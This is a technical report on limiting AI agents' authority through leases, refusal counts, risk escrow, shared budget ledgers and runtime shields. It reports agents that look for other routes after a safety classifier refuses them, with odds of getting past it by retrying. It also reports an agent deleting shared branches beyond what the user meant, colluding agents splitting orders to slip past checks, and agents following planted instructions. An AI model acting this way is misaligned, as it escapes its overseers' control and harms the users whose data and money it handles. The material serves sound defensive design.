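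The record has to match calls that are worded differently but request the same action. Rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent calls it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%. CapLease also depends on correct tool descriptions. When Xu and colleagues marked tools with side effects as read-only, unsafe actions went through in 97% of their security tests.

A record of used approvals stored inside the agent would not be enough, because many frameworks let a user return an agent to an earlier saved state. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that the restored agent may again hold an approval it has already used, with no memory of using it. The service will accept this approval a second time unless it keeps its own list of used approvals as well as checking that each one is genuine.

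### Leases and expiry

Asking a manager to confirm each of 50 deletions would be tedious, so a company may prefer a lease, which permits a class of actions for a limited time. *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), a company's IETF draft that has not been adopted as an internet standard, gives the example of an agent that may buy a certain class of supplies up to a total price and until a certain date. The lease needs a signed statement of its limits and a shared record of what the agent has reserved and spent. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), a lease also fixes the operation, its target and how far the agent may delegate it. The language model can propose a lease, but an ordinary program accepts or rejects it, and a lease can never be used to expand its own limits.

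An expiry time alone is a weak limit on a fast agent. If the maintenance agent deletes ten snapshots a second, a ten-minute lease allows 6,000 deletions, and the company has only 4,000 snapshots. The lease also needs a limit on the number of deletions.

Because approvals can expire, it also matters when they are checked. Suppose the manager approves a deletion at one o'clock, the finance department puts a hold on the snapshot at two, and the agent's queued request reaches the cloud provider at three. The approval was valid when the agent received it, but it no longer is. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies cases like this, in which an agent makes a lasting change under authority that has lapsed. The remedy is to check again, at the moment the change takes effect, that the approval is still valid and still refers to the same change.

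### Counting refusals

A system can also limit how often an agent may be refused before a person steps in. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier model judges each risky action in place of the user. After the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user to step in.

Such a limit is useful because, as software practitioners report in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents often look for another way to do what they were refused. Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of the dangerous actions in a set of 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, an agent would have a 43% chance of getting at least one past the classifier in three attempts and a 98% chance in twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier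 that refuses one version of a command will probably refuse a similar one, but the calculation shows why the number of attempts matters.

The classifier's mistakes are mostly about how much the user has permitted. Anthropic found that it usually recognised the danger of an action but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. It might treat approval of an earlier, similar action as consent to a larger one. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a software project), and the agent tried to delete a whole set from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on one computer.

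### Approval as a refill

When the maintenance agent has used its 50 deletions and asks for 50 more, the manager refills the budget by agreeing. If the manager agrees to every request, the budget doesn't limit the total number of deletions.

Developers seem to approve by habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, but neither fact easily explains the decline over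 a session.

Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval. An "always allow" button has a similar effect, since it turns approval for one action into permission with no limit on uses and no expiry. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that the button widens what the system trusts without making this obvious.

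Better permission prompts help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 people to use one of four displays to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
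| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. It is unclear whether the summary helped further, because the interval around the adjusted difference between the last two rows runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

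The maintenance agent's request for a refill should therefore show the total and not just the next step: "This would bring today's deletions to 1,000, and nobody has checked 950 of them against the backup records." Such requests should also be rare. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual actions. Plans may contain more to object to, but users probably think more carefully about one request for 1,000 deletions than about the last of twenty requests for 50 each.

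### Progressive Risk Vesting

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a permission budget that approvals cannot refill. Progressive Risk Vesting measures the budget in probability. The company defines a catastrophe, such as the permanent loss of a record it is required to keep, and sets δ, the highest acceptable chance of a catastrophe in one episode. This allowance goes into an escrow account that the agent can't alter.

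The method is meant for agents that start helper agents, which may start helpers of their own. Each helper begins in a sandbox, an environment in which external controls make the catastrophe impossible. The maintenance agent could start 100 helpers to examine copies of the company's storage records and draft lists of snapshots to delete. They would use none of δ, but they would use computing power, which needs its own limit. If the company counted reading confidential files as a catastrophe, an environment containing such files would not qualify as a sandbox.

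A helper leaves the sandbox when it requests an action, or access to a tool, that could cause the catastrophe. A program called the governor then does the following:

1. It applies fixed rules and refuses anything they forbid.
2. It works out a charge, a, which must be at least as large as the probability that this action causes a catastrophe, given everything known at that moment.
3. If the charge exceeds what is left in escrow, it refuses the request or asks for a narrower one.
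4. Otherwise, it deducts the charge and authorises the action once, as a single indivisible step.

The charge stays deducted even if the action goes well, and a retry counts as a new action. A person's approval creates a new request that goes through the same steps. To let the agent do more than the escrow allows, someone has to raise δ, which is a decision about the total risk of the job rather than one command.

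### Why the total risk stays under δ

Let H_i be the event that the i-th authorised action causes a catastrophe. Let p_i be its probability given the history before that action, including whatever led the agent to choose it. The governor makes sure that p_i ≤ a_i for every action and that the charges never add up to more than δ. Then, for the first n actions,

```
P(H_1 or ... or H_n)  ≤  P(H_1) + ... + P(H_n)
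                      =  E[p_1 + ... + p_n]
                      ≤  E[a_1 + ... + a_n]
                      ≤  δ
```

The first line adds up the separate probabilities, as the earlier ledger did by deducting 1% for every deletion. The second holds because averaging p_i over all possible histories gives the ordinary probability of H_i. The last two lines use the governor's two rules. The result holds for every n, so it covers a tree of helpers of any size.

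The charges can depend on what has happened so far, and nobody has to know in advance how many helpers there will be. This improves on the earlier ledger, whose charge was fixed.

Suppose δ is 0.01 and the maintenance agent makes three requests.

| Request | Charge | Left in escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a batch of checked snapshots | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Change the rule that removes old snapshots automatically | 0.003 | 0.003 |
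| Close an old storage account | 0.003 | 0 |

The governor will now refuse a fourth request that carries any risk, even if the first three actions went perfectly. If each charge equals the true probability, the chance of a catastrophe is at most 1%. It is 0.997% when the three risks are independent, 1% when no two can happen together, and 0.4% when the smaller risks happen only when the largest does too.

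The bound applies to one episode, so if the company starts a new job every day with a fresh δ of 0.01, it permits a catastrophe on up to 3.65 days a year on average. The escrow for lost records should therefore cover a longer period than one job, for the same reason that a lifetime total suits lost records better than a daily one.

### Charging when a helper gets authority

Wang considers the alternative of charging for every helper at the start and never returning the charge. Any plan that fits within the budget under that rule also fits under Progressive Risk Vesting, because the helpers that receive authority are a subset of those the agent starts.

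Wang simulated the difference with 200,000 episodes in which a program generates candidates of random quality, scores them imperfectly and picks the one with the highest score. The budget was 0.05 and the charge 0.01. Charging at the start allowed at most five candidates, while charging only for the chosen one allowed all 30. Generating 14 candidates worked best and raised average value after computing costs by 5.75%. Charging at the start is a weak baseline, however. A ledger that reserved risk for each helper and released it when the helper was discarded, as resource ledgers do with unspent money, would recover some of the difference.

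### Why an average isn't good enough

The governor's charge must be valid for the actions that reach the governor. Suppose half of all proposed deletions carry no risk and half have a 0.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. A monitor that can't distinguish the two kinds reports 0.3% for each deletion, which is correct on average.

Now suppose the agent can tell the cases apart because a script finds the harmless duplicates and hides them without deleting anything. Only the difficult cases go to the governor. The monitor still reports 0.3% for each, so three of them use 0.009 of the escrow, which is within a δ of 0.01, but their true risks add up to 0.018. The agent hasn't tried to deceive anyone, and a sensible designer would want it to send the difficult cases to the governor.

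In a tree of helpers, the same filtering can happen at every level. The monitor's designers would have to test it on requests that had passed through the same helpers and selection rules, because a random sample of proposals would not reveal the error. They would also have to retest it whenever those rules changed.

### The authority reproduction number

Wang also asks how risk grows when helpers with authority can start further helpers that receive authority too. Let m be the average number of sandboxed candidates that each authorised agent starts, and s the share of them that receive authority. The authority reproduction number is

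```
R_A = m × s
```

R_A is the average number of new authorised agents that each authorised agent creates, similar to the number epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. If each agent starts five candidates and one in ten receives authority, R_A is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Starting from one authorised agent, the expected total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 authorised agents. If each has a 0.001 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 2 × 0.001 = 0.002. In general, when R_A is below 1 and the risk per agent, p, is small, the total risk is about p / (1 − R_A).

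Authorising a larger share changes the result dramatically. With exactly five candidates per agent, independent risks and no limit on the size of the tree, Wang's equation gives these totals:

| Share authorised | R_A | Total risk if p = 0.001 | Total risk if p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 5 | 1.0 | About 5% | About 1.6% |
| 3 in 10 | 1.5 | About 68% | About 68% |

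In the last row, making each agent ten times safer barely reduces the chance of a catastrophe. There is a 68% chance that the tree of authorised agents never stops growing, and in an endless tree some agent eventually causes a catastrophe, however small p is. The number of sandboxed candidates doesn't matter by itself, because an agent could start 50 of them and keep R_A at 0.5 by authorising one in 100 on average.

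Real jobs end, so the 68% floor would not apply to them exactly, and real agents often fail together because they share a model or a tool. Wang therefore offers the calculation as a diagnostic, while the escrow enforces the limit. With δ at 0.01 and a charge of 0.001 per authorised agent, the escrow stops the tree after ten agents, whatever R_A is. The reproduction number helps a designer judge in advance whether a job is likely to finish before reaching that limit.

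For jobs where R_A stays safely below 1, Wang derives a weight on risk, much like the Lagrange multiplier in training. Under certain conditions, the best plan authorises another helper only if the helper's expected value per unit of risk is at least that weight. This version limits the average total charge over many episodes, while the escrow limits the total charge in every episode.

### Where the probabilities would come from

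All of this assumes that someone can supply a valid charge, and it isn't clear that anyone can for a new kind of action. Wang concedes that the proof takes the charges as given and doesn't show how to learn them, and that a change in circumstances or a deliberate attack could invalidate a previously sound estimate.

A company has no trials of a novel action, and it would need many to show that even a familiar action's risk is small. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.003, it would need about 1,000 independent trials without a catastrophe. Those trials would also have to resemble the requests that reach the governor.

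One reply is that a charge can be valid without predicting the outcome of each case. Deleting the ledgers was certain to cause a loss, but nobody knew that at the time. If all anyone knew was that three of 1,000 snapshots were irreplaceable, 0.003 was the correct charge for deleting any one of them. The proof can also be adjusted for errors of a known size. If the true probabilities are at most twice the charges, the total risk is at most 2δ, so the company can halve δ to compensate. It can't make this correction reliably if it doesn't know whether the error is a factor of two or 300.

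The governor could also charge an unfamiliar action the whole escrow or refuse it. That is safe, but like the highest-cost rule for unidentified effects, it would leave an agent with a shell little room to work. It would be more practical to replace the unfamiliar action with one whose risk is easier to bound. For example, the governor could turn every deletion into a move to a holding area that keeps snapshots for a year. The risk would then depend mainly on how reliable the holding area is and whether anybody who needs a file would notice it was missing within a year. The company can study both.

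Every system that lets an agent act accepts some probability of harm, whether or not anybody writes it down. A limit of 50 deletions a day doesn't guarantee that the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. Progressive Risk Vesting does, but the guarantee is only as reliable as the charges. If the charges are guesses, the escrow is a points system like the 0, 1, 4 scale. It may still be useful for stopping an agent that has taken many risks, but it doesn't bound the probability of catastrophe.

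No experiment yet shows how well the method works in practice. Wang's two numerical studies used equations and random numbers rather than language models, and Wang states that they don't estimate the safety of real agents. The paper proposes tests in disposable coding environments and on AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks, comparing the governor with free use of authority and with charging at the start. The most informative measurement for the objection about probabilities would be how often approved requests caused harm, compared with what the governor had charged for them. Wang lists this as a secondary measurement.

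## One budget shared by many agents

Spending limits on individual agents cap the total only if somebody also controls the number of agents. If the maintenance agent may spend $100 a day and can start ten helpers with the same allowance, together they can spend $1,100 a day. The company could instead divide $100 equally among the eleven agents in advance. This would cap the total at $100, but each agent would get about $9, so none could pay for a $20 scan, even on a day when the others spend nothing.

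Many companies rely on their agents not all spending at once. That works until something gives every agent the same reason to spend.

### The conservation rule

Agents can share a budget safely if they treat it like cash, so that an agent that hands money to a helper no longer has it. An agent's own spending, plus everything it hands to its helpers, must be at most what it received:

```
own(A) + B(helper 1) + ... + B(helper k) ≤ B(A)
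```

Here B(A) is the amount agent A received. Suppose the maintenance agent receives $100, spends $30 and gives $60 to a helper that reviews snapshots. The reviewer spends $30 and gives $25 to a scanner, which has no helpers.

| Agent | Received | Own spending | Handed on | Bound on spending by the agent and everyone below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | $25 | At most $25 | $0 | $25 |
| Reviewer | $60 | $30 | $25 | $30 + $25 = $55 |
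| Maintenance agent | $100 | $30 | $60 | $30 + $60 = $90 |

The proof that the total stays within $100 works upwards from the bottom row. The scanner can't spend more than it received. The reviewer's branch therefore costs at most $55, which is within its $60. The maintenance agent's bound uses only the fact that the reviewer's branch stays within $60, so it would still hold if the reviewer had a hundred helpers. If T(A) is the total spent by A and everyone below it, the general step is

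```
T(A) = own(A) + T(helper 1) + ... + T(helper k)
     ≤ own(A) + B(helper 1) + ... + B(helper k)
     ≤ B(A)
```

The second line holds because each helper's branch has already been shown to stay within its budget, and the third is the rule itself.

A weaker rule requires only that the helpers' budgets add up to at most the parent's, which leaves out the parent's own spending. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, point out that the proof can then only limit total spending to own(A) + B(A). In the example, the first two agents could each spend $100 and also pass on $100, so with the scanner's $100 the total would be $300.

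It's easy to forget that an orchestrator (an agent that divides a job among others) needs part of the budget for itself. In Talluri and colleagues' own worked example, an orchestrator has 30 iterations and 100 tool calls and hands all of them to three helpers. The check passes because it adds up only the helpers' shares. Under the rule in the proof, the orchestrator couldn't take any steps itself.

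### Two systems that enforce the rule

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a case from late 2025 in which two of four research agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill reached $47,000. In the paper's system, an orchestrator gives each helper a contract with a budget, holds back a reserve of typically 10% to 15%, and returns any unused budget to a common pool.

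They tested it on 50 research topics, with a researcher, an analyst and a report writer sharing 100,000 tokens. The budgets handed out never added up to more than the total, which is what the paper means by zero conservation violations. Actual spending was less well controlled. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the monitor, like the checkpoints described earlier, acted only between calls. If the other agents had used the remaining 60,000, the total would have reached 116,000, and a 15% reserve would have been 1,000 tokens too small to cover the overrun. The conservation proof assumes that each agent stays within its own budget, so when a late check lets an agent at the bottom of the tree overspend, the budgets above it are no longer guaranteed to hold.

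In another of Ye and Tan's tests, one agent wrote code and a second reviewed it. A budget of 50,000 tokens and a limit of three rounds reduced average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The pair solved 52.9% of the problems with these limits and 60.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Without these limits, the pair could take up to six rounds, so the lower round limit, and not just the token budget, may explain part of the saving.

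Talluri and colleagues check the plan before the first model call. Their program visits every agent and every link between agents once, and rejects the plan if the budgets don't fit. This catches a bad division of the budget before the agents spend any of it, but someone has to set a ceiling on each parent agent's own spending in advance.

A counter then has to keep each agent within its share during the run. The published algorithm counts tool calls only after they run, so an agent that has made 99 of its 100 calls can issue five more at once and reach 104.

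The proof also assumes that every tool call has a fixed cost. When costs vary, only the average is bounded, and Talluri and colleagues add a formula that bounds the chance of a large overrun. With their settings and a budget of 100,000 tokens, the chance of using twice the budget is at most about 1 in 67,000. But the chance of a 10% overrun is at most 89%, which is almost no assurance. They tested on a stand-in for real software projects, and all five multi-agent jobs finished using about 6,000 tokens each, which provides little evidence about what happens near a budget limit.

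### Copies, retries and lost messages

The conservation proof assumes that money leaves the parent when it reaches the helper. Agents on different machines must exchange messages to arrange this. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines what happens when those messages go wrong.

The simplest failure is copying the balance, which has the same effect as the missing lock in Khan's test. If two helpers each hold a copy that shows one purchase left, both can buy. Merging the copies then gives a balance of zero, which looks correct even though the helpers have made two purchases. A similar error can occur when branches of a job rejoin. If two helpers report the same $40, an agent that adds their reports gets a balance of $80.

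Retries can also inflate a helper's budget. If a parent sends a helper $20 and gets no reply, it may send the message again, and a helper that counts both messages has $40. Giving each transfer a unique number, and reusing that number on retries, lets the helper count the transfer only once, much as a fixed key lets a bank recognise a repeated payment.

A lost reply is harder to deal with when agents share a budget. The rule that money stays reserved while an outcome is unknown matters more, because another agent may be ready to spend it. Suppose a parent agent is allowed two purchases and gives one each to helpers A and B.

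| Event | If a timeout returns the purchase | If an unknown purchase stays charged |
|---|---|---|
| B buys | 1 made | 1 made |
| A sends an order, but the reply gets lost | 1 made, 1 unknown | 1 made, 1 unknown |
| The parent stops waiting for A | A's purchase returns to the parent, which gives it to B | Nothing moves |
| B asks to buy again | 2 made, 1 unknown | Refused |
| A's order goes through | **3 made** | **2 made** |

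Every division of the budget in the middle column obeyed the conservation rule, and no timeout is long enough to rule this failure out.

Zhu and Wang therefore keep track of every unit until its fate is certain:

```
available + in transit + reserved + unknown + spent + written off = issued
```

A unit in transit has left the sender, but the recipient hasn't yet accepted it, so neither can spend it. A reserved unit belongs to an order that the agent hasn't sent. Once the agent sends the order, the unit counts as unknown until a receipt settles the charge. A refund requires proof that the service never accepted the order and will refuse it from now on. If nobody can find out whether the service charged for the order, an administrator can write the unit off, and it never becomes available again.

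When a worker seems to have crashed, the service must stop accepting new orders from it before a replacement can use the money. Orders the service has already accepted may still go through, so they remain charged.

This accounting can leave money in the budget that helpers are unable to spend. Zhu and Wang prove that some loss of availability is unavoidable. Suppose one unassigned purchase is left when a network failure cuts two helpers off from each other. If the company wants either helper to be able to use the purchase without asking, each must approve a request when it is the only one to receive one. Neither can tell whether the other has also received a request, so if both do, both approve, and the company makes one purchase too many. To prevent this, the company has to assign the purchase to one of them beforehand or make them wait until the connection returns.

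To test the design, Zhu and Wang had a program explore all 16,592 reachable states of a small version with two units and two agents. It found no violation. When they changed the rules so that a timeout returned the money, the program found a failure within a few steps. They also ran ten scenarios on real databases, killing processes nine times at awkward moments, and again found no violation.

The tests checked whether the accounts survive crashes, so they used no language models. The database version also left out transfers between separate stores and the merging of branches. The guarantee holds only if every order passes through a gateway that follows the protocol.

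### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler apply a shared ledger to residual loss, which is what remains lost after recovery. The ledger has to estimate this loss, whereas units of money or purchases have a known size. They tested the ledger in a simulation of a company with fifty purchasing agents.

Each agent buys for one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000 at a limited rate. The company tolerates a total loss of $250,000 in a trading day. The simulated day has 1,000 steps. An agent normally has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order at each step, but a supplier's price alert raises this to 5% for 50 steps. On average, the agents together propose 125 orders during the alert and about 24 during the rest of the day.

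The median order is worth about $15,000. The company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, so the average loss on a $15,000 order is $3,750. The ledger charges $7,800 for that order because the loss is at most 52% of the value for 95% of orders.

Each agent belongs to a workflow, a group of agents working on the same process, and each workflow belongs to the company. All three levels have ledgers. When an agent proposes an order, the system reserves the charge in advance, as a single agent's ledger does, but on all three levels at once:

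1. It works out the charge from the type of order, which the trusted registry described earlier identifies.
2. It locks the ledgers of the agent, its workflow and the company.
3. It checks whether the charge fits within what is left on every ledger.
4. If any ledger lacks room, it refuses the order and changes nothing. Otherwise, it reserves the charge on all three.
5. It confirms the reservation when the order goes through, or cancels it if the order doesn't.

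Suppose an agent proposes a $20,000 order, for which the charge is $10,400.

| Ledger | Limit | Already reserved or committed | With this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $30,000 | $8,000 | $18,400 |
| Workflow | $150,000 | $90,000 | $100,400 |
| Company | $250,000 | $242,000 | $252,400 |

The system refuses the order, although the agent has used less than a third of its own limit.

Here the limits at one level can add up to more than the limit above them. Fifty agents with $30,000 each have limits totaling $1.5 million, but the company's ledger has to approve every order, so agents can use whatever others leave. However, an agent that can't reach the ledger can't buy anything. In a test on one computer, a reservation and its confirmation took 2.6 microseconds, but the test didn't save anything to disk or coordinate with other machines, as a real ledger would need to.

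### Local checks against a shared ledger

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compared this ledger with local checks, which enforce only each agent's order-size and rate limits. They ran each setting 300 times and kept the tolerance at $250,000 as they added agents.

| Agents | Average loss with local checks | Average loss with the shared ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |
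| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

With fifty agents, local checks approved every order, and the loss exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, by $350,000 on average. With the ledger, the loss stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs. From this result, the paper calculates with 95% confidence that the ledger would fail in at most 1.3% of such runs.

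The largest figure, 48 times, follows almost directly from the design. The tolerance stayed fixed while the number of agents rose from fifty to a thousand, and the overrun grew in the same proportion. The ledger's 0.48 is the average loss, 25% of an order's value, divided by the 52% charged for each order in a full ledger.

A simulation like this can show that agents can each obey their own limits and still together exceed the company's, and that a shared ledger prevents this when its charges are right. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose the order sizes, the recovery rates and the strength of the alert, so the results don't show how often real agents would overspend. More runs would make the 1.3% figure more precise but no more informative about a real company. The researchers acknowledge that constructing the charges, rather than learning them from experience, makes the ledger look safer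 than it might be in practice.

Stopping all purchases once losses reached the tolerance worked less well, because the system acted only after the orders had gone through. Losses averaged 1.03 times the tolerance when the system detected them instantly and 2.2 times when it detected them 50 steps late. Colluding agents who split a purchase into smaller ones moved $1.5 million past the local checks but only $459,000 past the ledger, no matter how small the pieces were.

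### Declared charges and actual losses

The ledger guarantees that declared charges stay within the limit, provided that it identifies every agent correctly, always uses the current balance, counts a repeated message only once and receives its charges from a trusted source. Actual losses can still exceed the limit if the charges are too low. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several ways in which the charges might be too low.

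| What went wrong | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Charges were half the correct amount | 32% |
| Colluding agents had irreversible transfers labelled as refundable | 77% |
| The alert also reduced average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| Recovery fell in the same way, and charges rose five steps late | 39% |

Halving the charges or doubling the budget lets the agents buy about twice as much before the ledger is full. When the budget was doubled, losses exceeded the tolerance in 33% of runs. When the charges were four times the correct amount, the ledger let through only 5% of the value that agents proposed. A manager would soon notice charges that are too high, because almost nothing would get bought, but would not notice charges that are too low until the losses arrived.

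With false labels, the colluding agents moved $1.0 million instead of $459,000. The registry is meant to prevent such labels, so the difference shows how much depends on the registry.

The third failure can happen without an attacker, even if every charge is correct for an ordinary day. The alert that makes all the agents buy also makes their purchases harder to undo. When recovery falls to 25%, a $15,000 order loses $11,250 on average, well above its $7,800 charge, but the ledger still shows a balance within the limit.

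Raising the charges during the alert fixes this only if the system detects the change almost immediately. A delay of ten steps out of fifty was no better than having no detector. The agents propose about 2.5 orders per step during the alert, or about 25 in ten steps. At the median order size, charges on those orders would total $195,000, so most of a full day's budget could be gone before the higher charges applied.

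It is still worth distinguishing between types of purchase when the labels are right. On a mixture of refundable and final purchases, the ledger allowed 1.8 times as much value as a cap on face value, and 1.7 times as much as the best cap that used one loss estimate for every type. Its advantage over the face-value cap fell to 1.2 times when the types were more alike.

### Slow campaigns and ordinary work

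The simulated budget refills at the end of each trading day, so an attacker can spread a campaign over several days. In a test with three budget periods, refilling let through 72% of such a campaign. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a single limit of 1.5 times the tolerance for the whole campaign, which they describe as "an outage or a no-op". The outage would occur because ordinary purchases typically use about 85% of one period's budget. Three periods of normal work need 2.55 times that budget, so a limit of 1.5 would run out before the end of the second period.

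A burst of buying within one day has a similar effect on honest agents. With a budget equal to the tolerance, all the ordinary orders before the alert and 14% of those during it went through. With half that budget, 93% of ordinary orders before the alert still went through. But once buying during the alert had used up the budget, later orders had to wait for the refill, whatever their purpose.

Letting a separate authority approve up to 50 extra orders per period restored 93% of the work after the alert and added $75,000 of exposure. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler don't count approved exposure as an overrun, so the company could lose more than $250,000 in a run that they class as safe. This choice is defensible if somebody considers each request, but people often approve agents' actions without considering them.

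Smaller budgets inside the main one also protect honest agents. When one workflow misbehaved, another completed only 48% of its work under a single company-wide ledger. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the company's budget raised that share to 89%. With each agent limited to 5%, forty colluding agents could move $200,000 instead of $459,000.

### Whether agents act together

A shared ledger matters most when many agents take the same costly action at once. To see whether they do, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to help simulated customers. Actions with outside effects, such as payments, deletions and messages, made up 22% of the tool calls.

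They took 165 τ-bench tasks that agents had attempted at least three times, and treated the attempts at each task as a group of agents facing the same situation. The agents' choices of outside effect matched more often than chance would predict, by up to 198 standard deviations. This agreement is almost inevitable, since agents that receive the same refund request ought to make the refund. The fifty purchasing agents had separate product lines, so their agreement would need some other cause.

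The AgentDojo runs are more relevant because the agents were working on different tasks when they read the same planted instruction. Across 35 such instructions, each with at least 20 runs, an average of 84% of the runs contained the same outside effect, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%. However, the analysis sorted tool calls by broad words such as "send" and "create", so two agents could match just because both had ordinary messages to send.

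These results make it plausible that one piece of text can push many agents into the same kind of action. Neither benchmark records recoveries, so the results don't show whether the resulting losses also become harder to recover, which caused overruns in 59% of the simulated runs. A company could check its own accounts for this by comparing how much suppliers refunded for cancelled orders on ordinary days and on days when prices jumped.

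## Runtime monitors as shields

A ledger rejects a charge that would exceed the budget, but it doesn't check what state the rejection leaves the job in. An agent may spend part of its budget on the first half of a job and then have too little left to finish or undo it. To prevent this, a runtime monitor has to account for charges beyond the next one. Reinforcement learning has a well-developed theory of such monitors, called shields.

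### How a shield works

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a controller for a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while a valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The controller learns to save energy, and the shield makes it follow these rules.

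Building and using the shield takes four steps:

1. Write the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For example, G(level < 100) means that the level is below 100 at every moment.
2. Build a simplified model of the environment. It can leave out most details, but it must allow everything relevant that the real environment might do.
3. Combine the rules and the model into a game between the controller and the environment. Compute W, the set of states from which the controller can keep following the rules whatever the environment does.
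4. While the controller runs, allow only the actions that lead to a state in W:

```
allowed(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) is in W }
```

Here g is the current state of the game, l is the latest observation, and δ gives the next state after action a.

For the tank, the shield blocks the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second could bring the level to 100. A monitor that only compared the current level with the limit would act too late, because the valve would already be open and have to stay open.

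The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it isn't allowed. The second arrangement works even if the agent has no information about the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent can break the rules only if the environment first does something the model excludes. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and events so far, the action would create a risk of breaking the rules and no later choice could remove that risk.

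### What a tool-using agent lacks

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent makes its choices. *Follow the STARs* (2025), a later paper on shielding, notes that shields treat the policy as a black box, so a language model could in principle replace the controller. The other requirements are harder to meet.

| What the guarantee needs | Water tank | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about facts the shield can observe | The water level | Whether a snapshot is the only copy, which the provider doesn't report |
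| A finite list of actions | Open or close the valve | Any command or script |
| A model that covers everything the environment might do | Inflow of at most 2 litres a second | Colleagues, suppliers and other programs, whose behaviour nobody can fully list |
| Control over every action | One valve | A shell and stored passwords that may offer a way around the shield |

The company can meet some of these requirements by giving the agent less access. If the company removes the shell and sends every request through a gateway that accepts only ten kinds, the shield has a short list of actions and controls all of them. It can also choose rules that the shield can check, such as the earlier ban on deleting snapshots that the finance department has marked.

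### Enforcing a running total

A spending limit is one of the easier rules for a shield to enforce, because the ledger already tracks the total. In temporal logic, the rule is G(total ≤ B), where B is the budget. To enforce it by blocking actions, the shield needs an upper bound on each action's charge before the action runs.

Suppose the agent has spent s and proposes an action whose cost, c, becomes known only afterwards. If c has no known upper bound, it might exceed the remaining budget, B − s, however little the agent has spent. The shield could then guarantee the limit only by refusing every action without a known bound. If c is known to be at most u, the shield can apply the ledger's reservation rule and allow the action only if s + u ≤ B. This is no stricter than necessary if u is the largest cost that could occur. Even a more sophisticated monitor would need the bound, because the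 actual cost is known only after the agent has incurred it.

Some charges also build up while the agent does nothing, such as rent on a cloud disk, and a shield that only blocks actions can't stop them. The shield therefore has to make sure the agent keeps enough money to cancel the rental.

### Exit costs

Suppose the maintenance agent is moving the company's archive to a new provider and has 15 units left in its budget. The migration uses 10 units. If it fails, a rollback uses 8 more, and each provider holds half the files until the rollback is done.

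A check on the next charge alone would let the migration start, because it takes 10 units and the agent has 15. If the migration fails, the agent has only 5 units left, which isn't enough for the rollback. The ledger has kept total spending within the budget, but the company's archive is left split in two.

The shield needs a second rule, which says that the agent must always be able to afford a safe stopping point. Let exit(s') be the most that the agent might have to pay to get from state s' to such a point by the cheapest reliable route. The shield then allows an action only if

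```
u + exit(s') ≤ balance    for every state s' the action might lead to
```

The migration needs 10 + 8 = 18 units, so the shield blocks it when only 15 are available. Similarly, the water tank's shield allows the valve to open only if the tank has room for the three seconds of inflow that must follow.

If the migration succeeds, the agent can spend the 8 units reserved for a rollback on something else. Risky jobs therefore use less of the budget when the agent does them one at a time. Two simultaneous migrations need 36 units because both might fail. Two in a row need only 28 if the first succeeds, with 10 for the first and 18 for the second.

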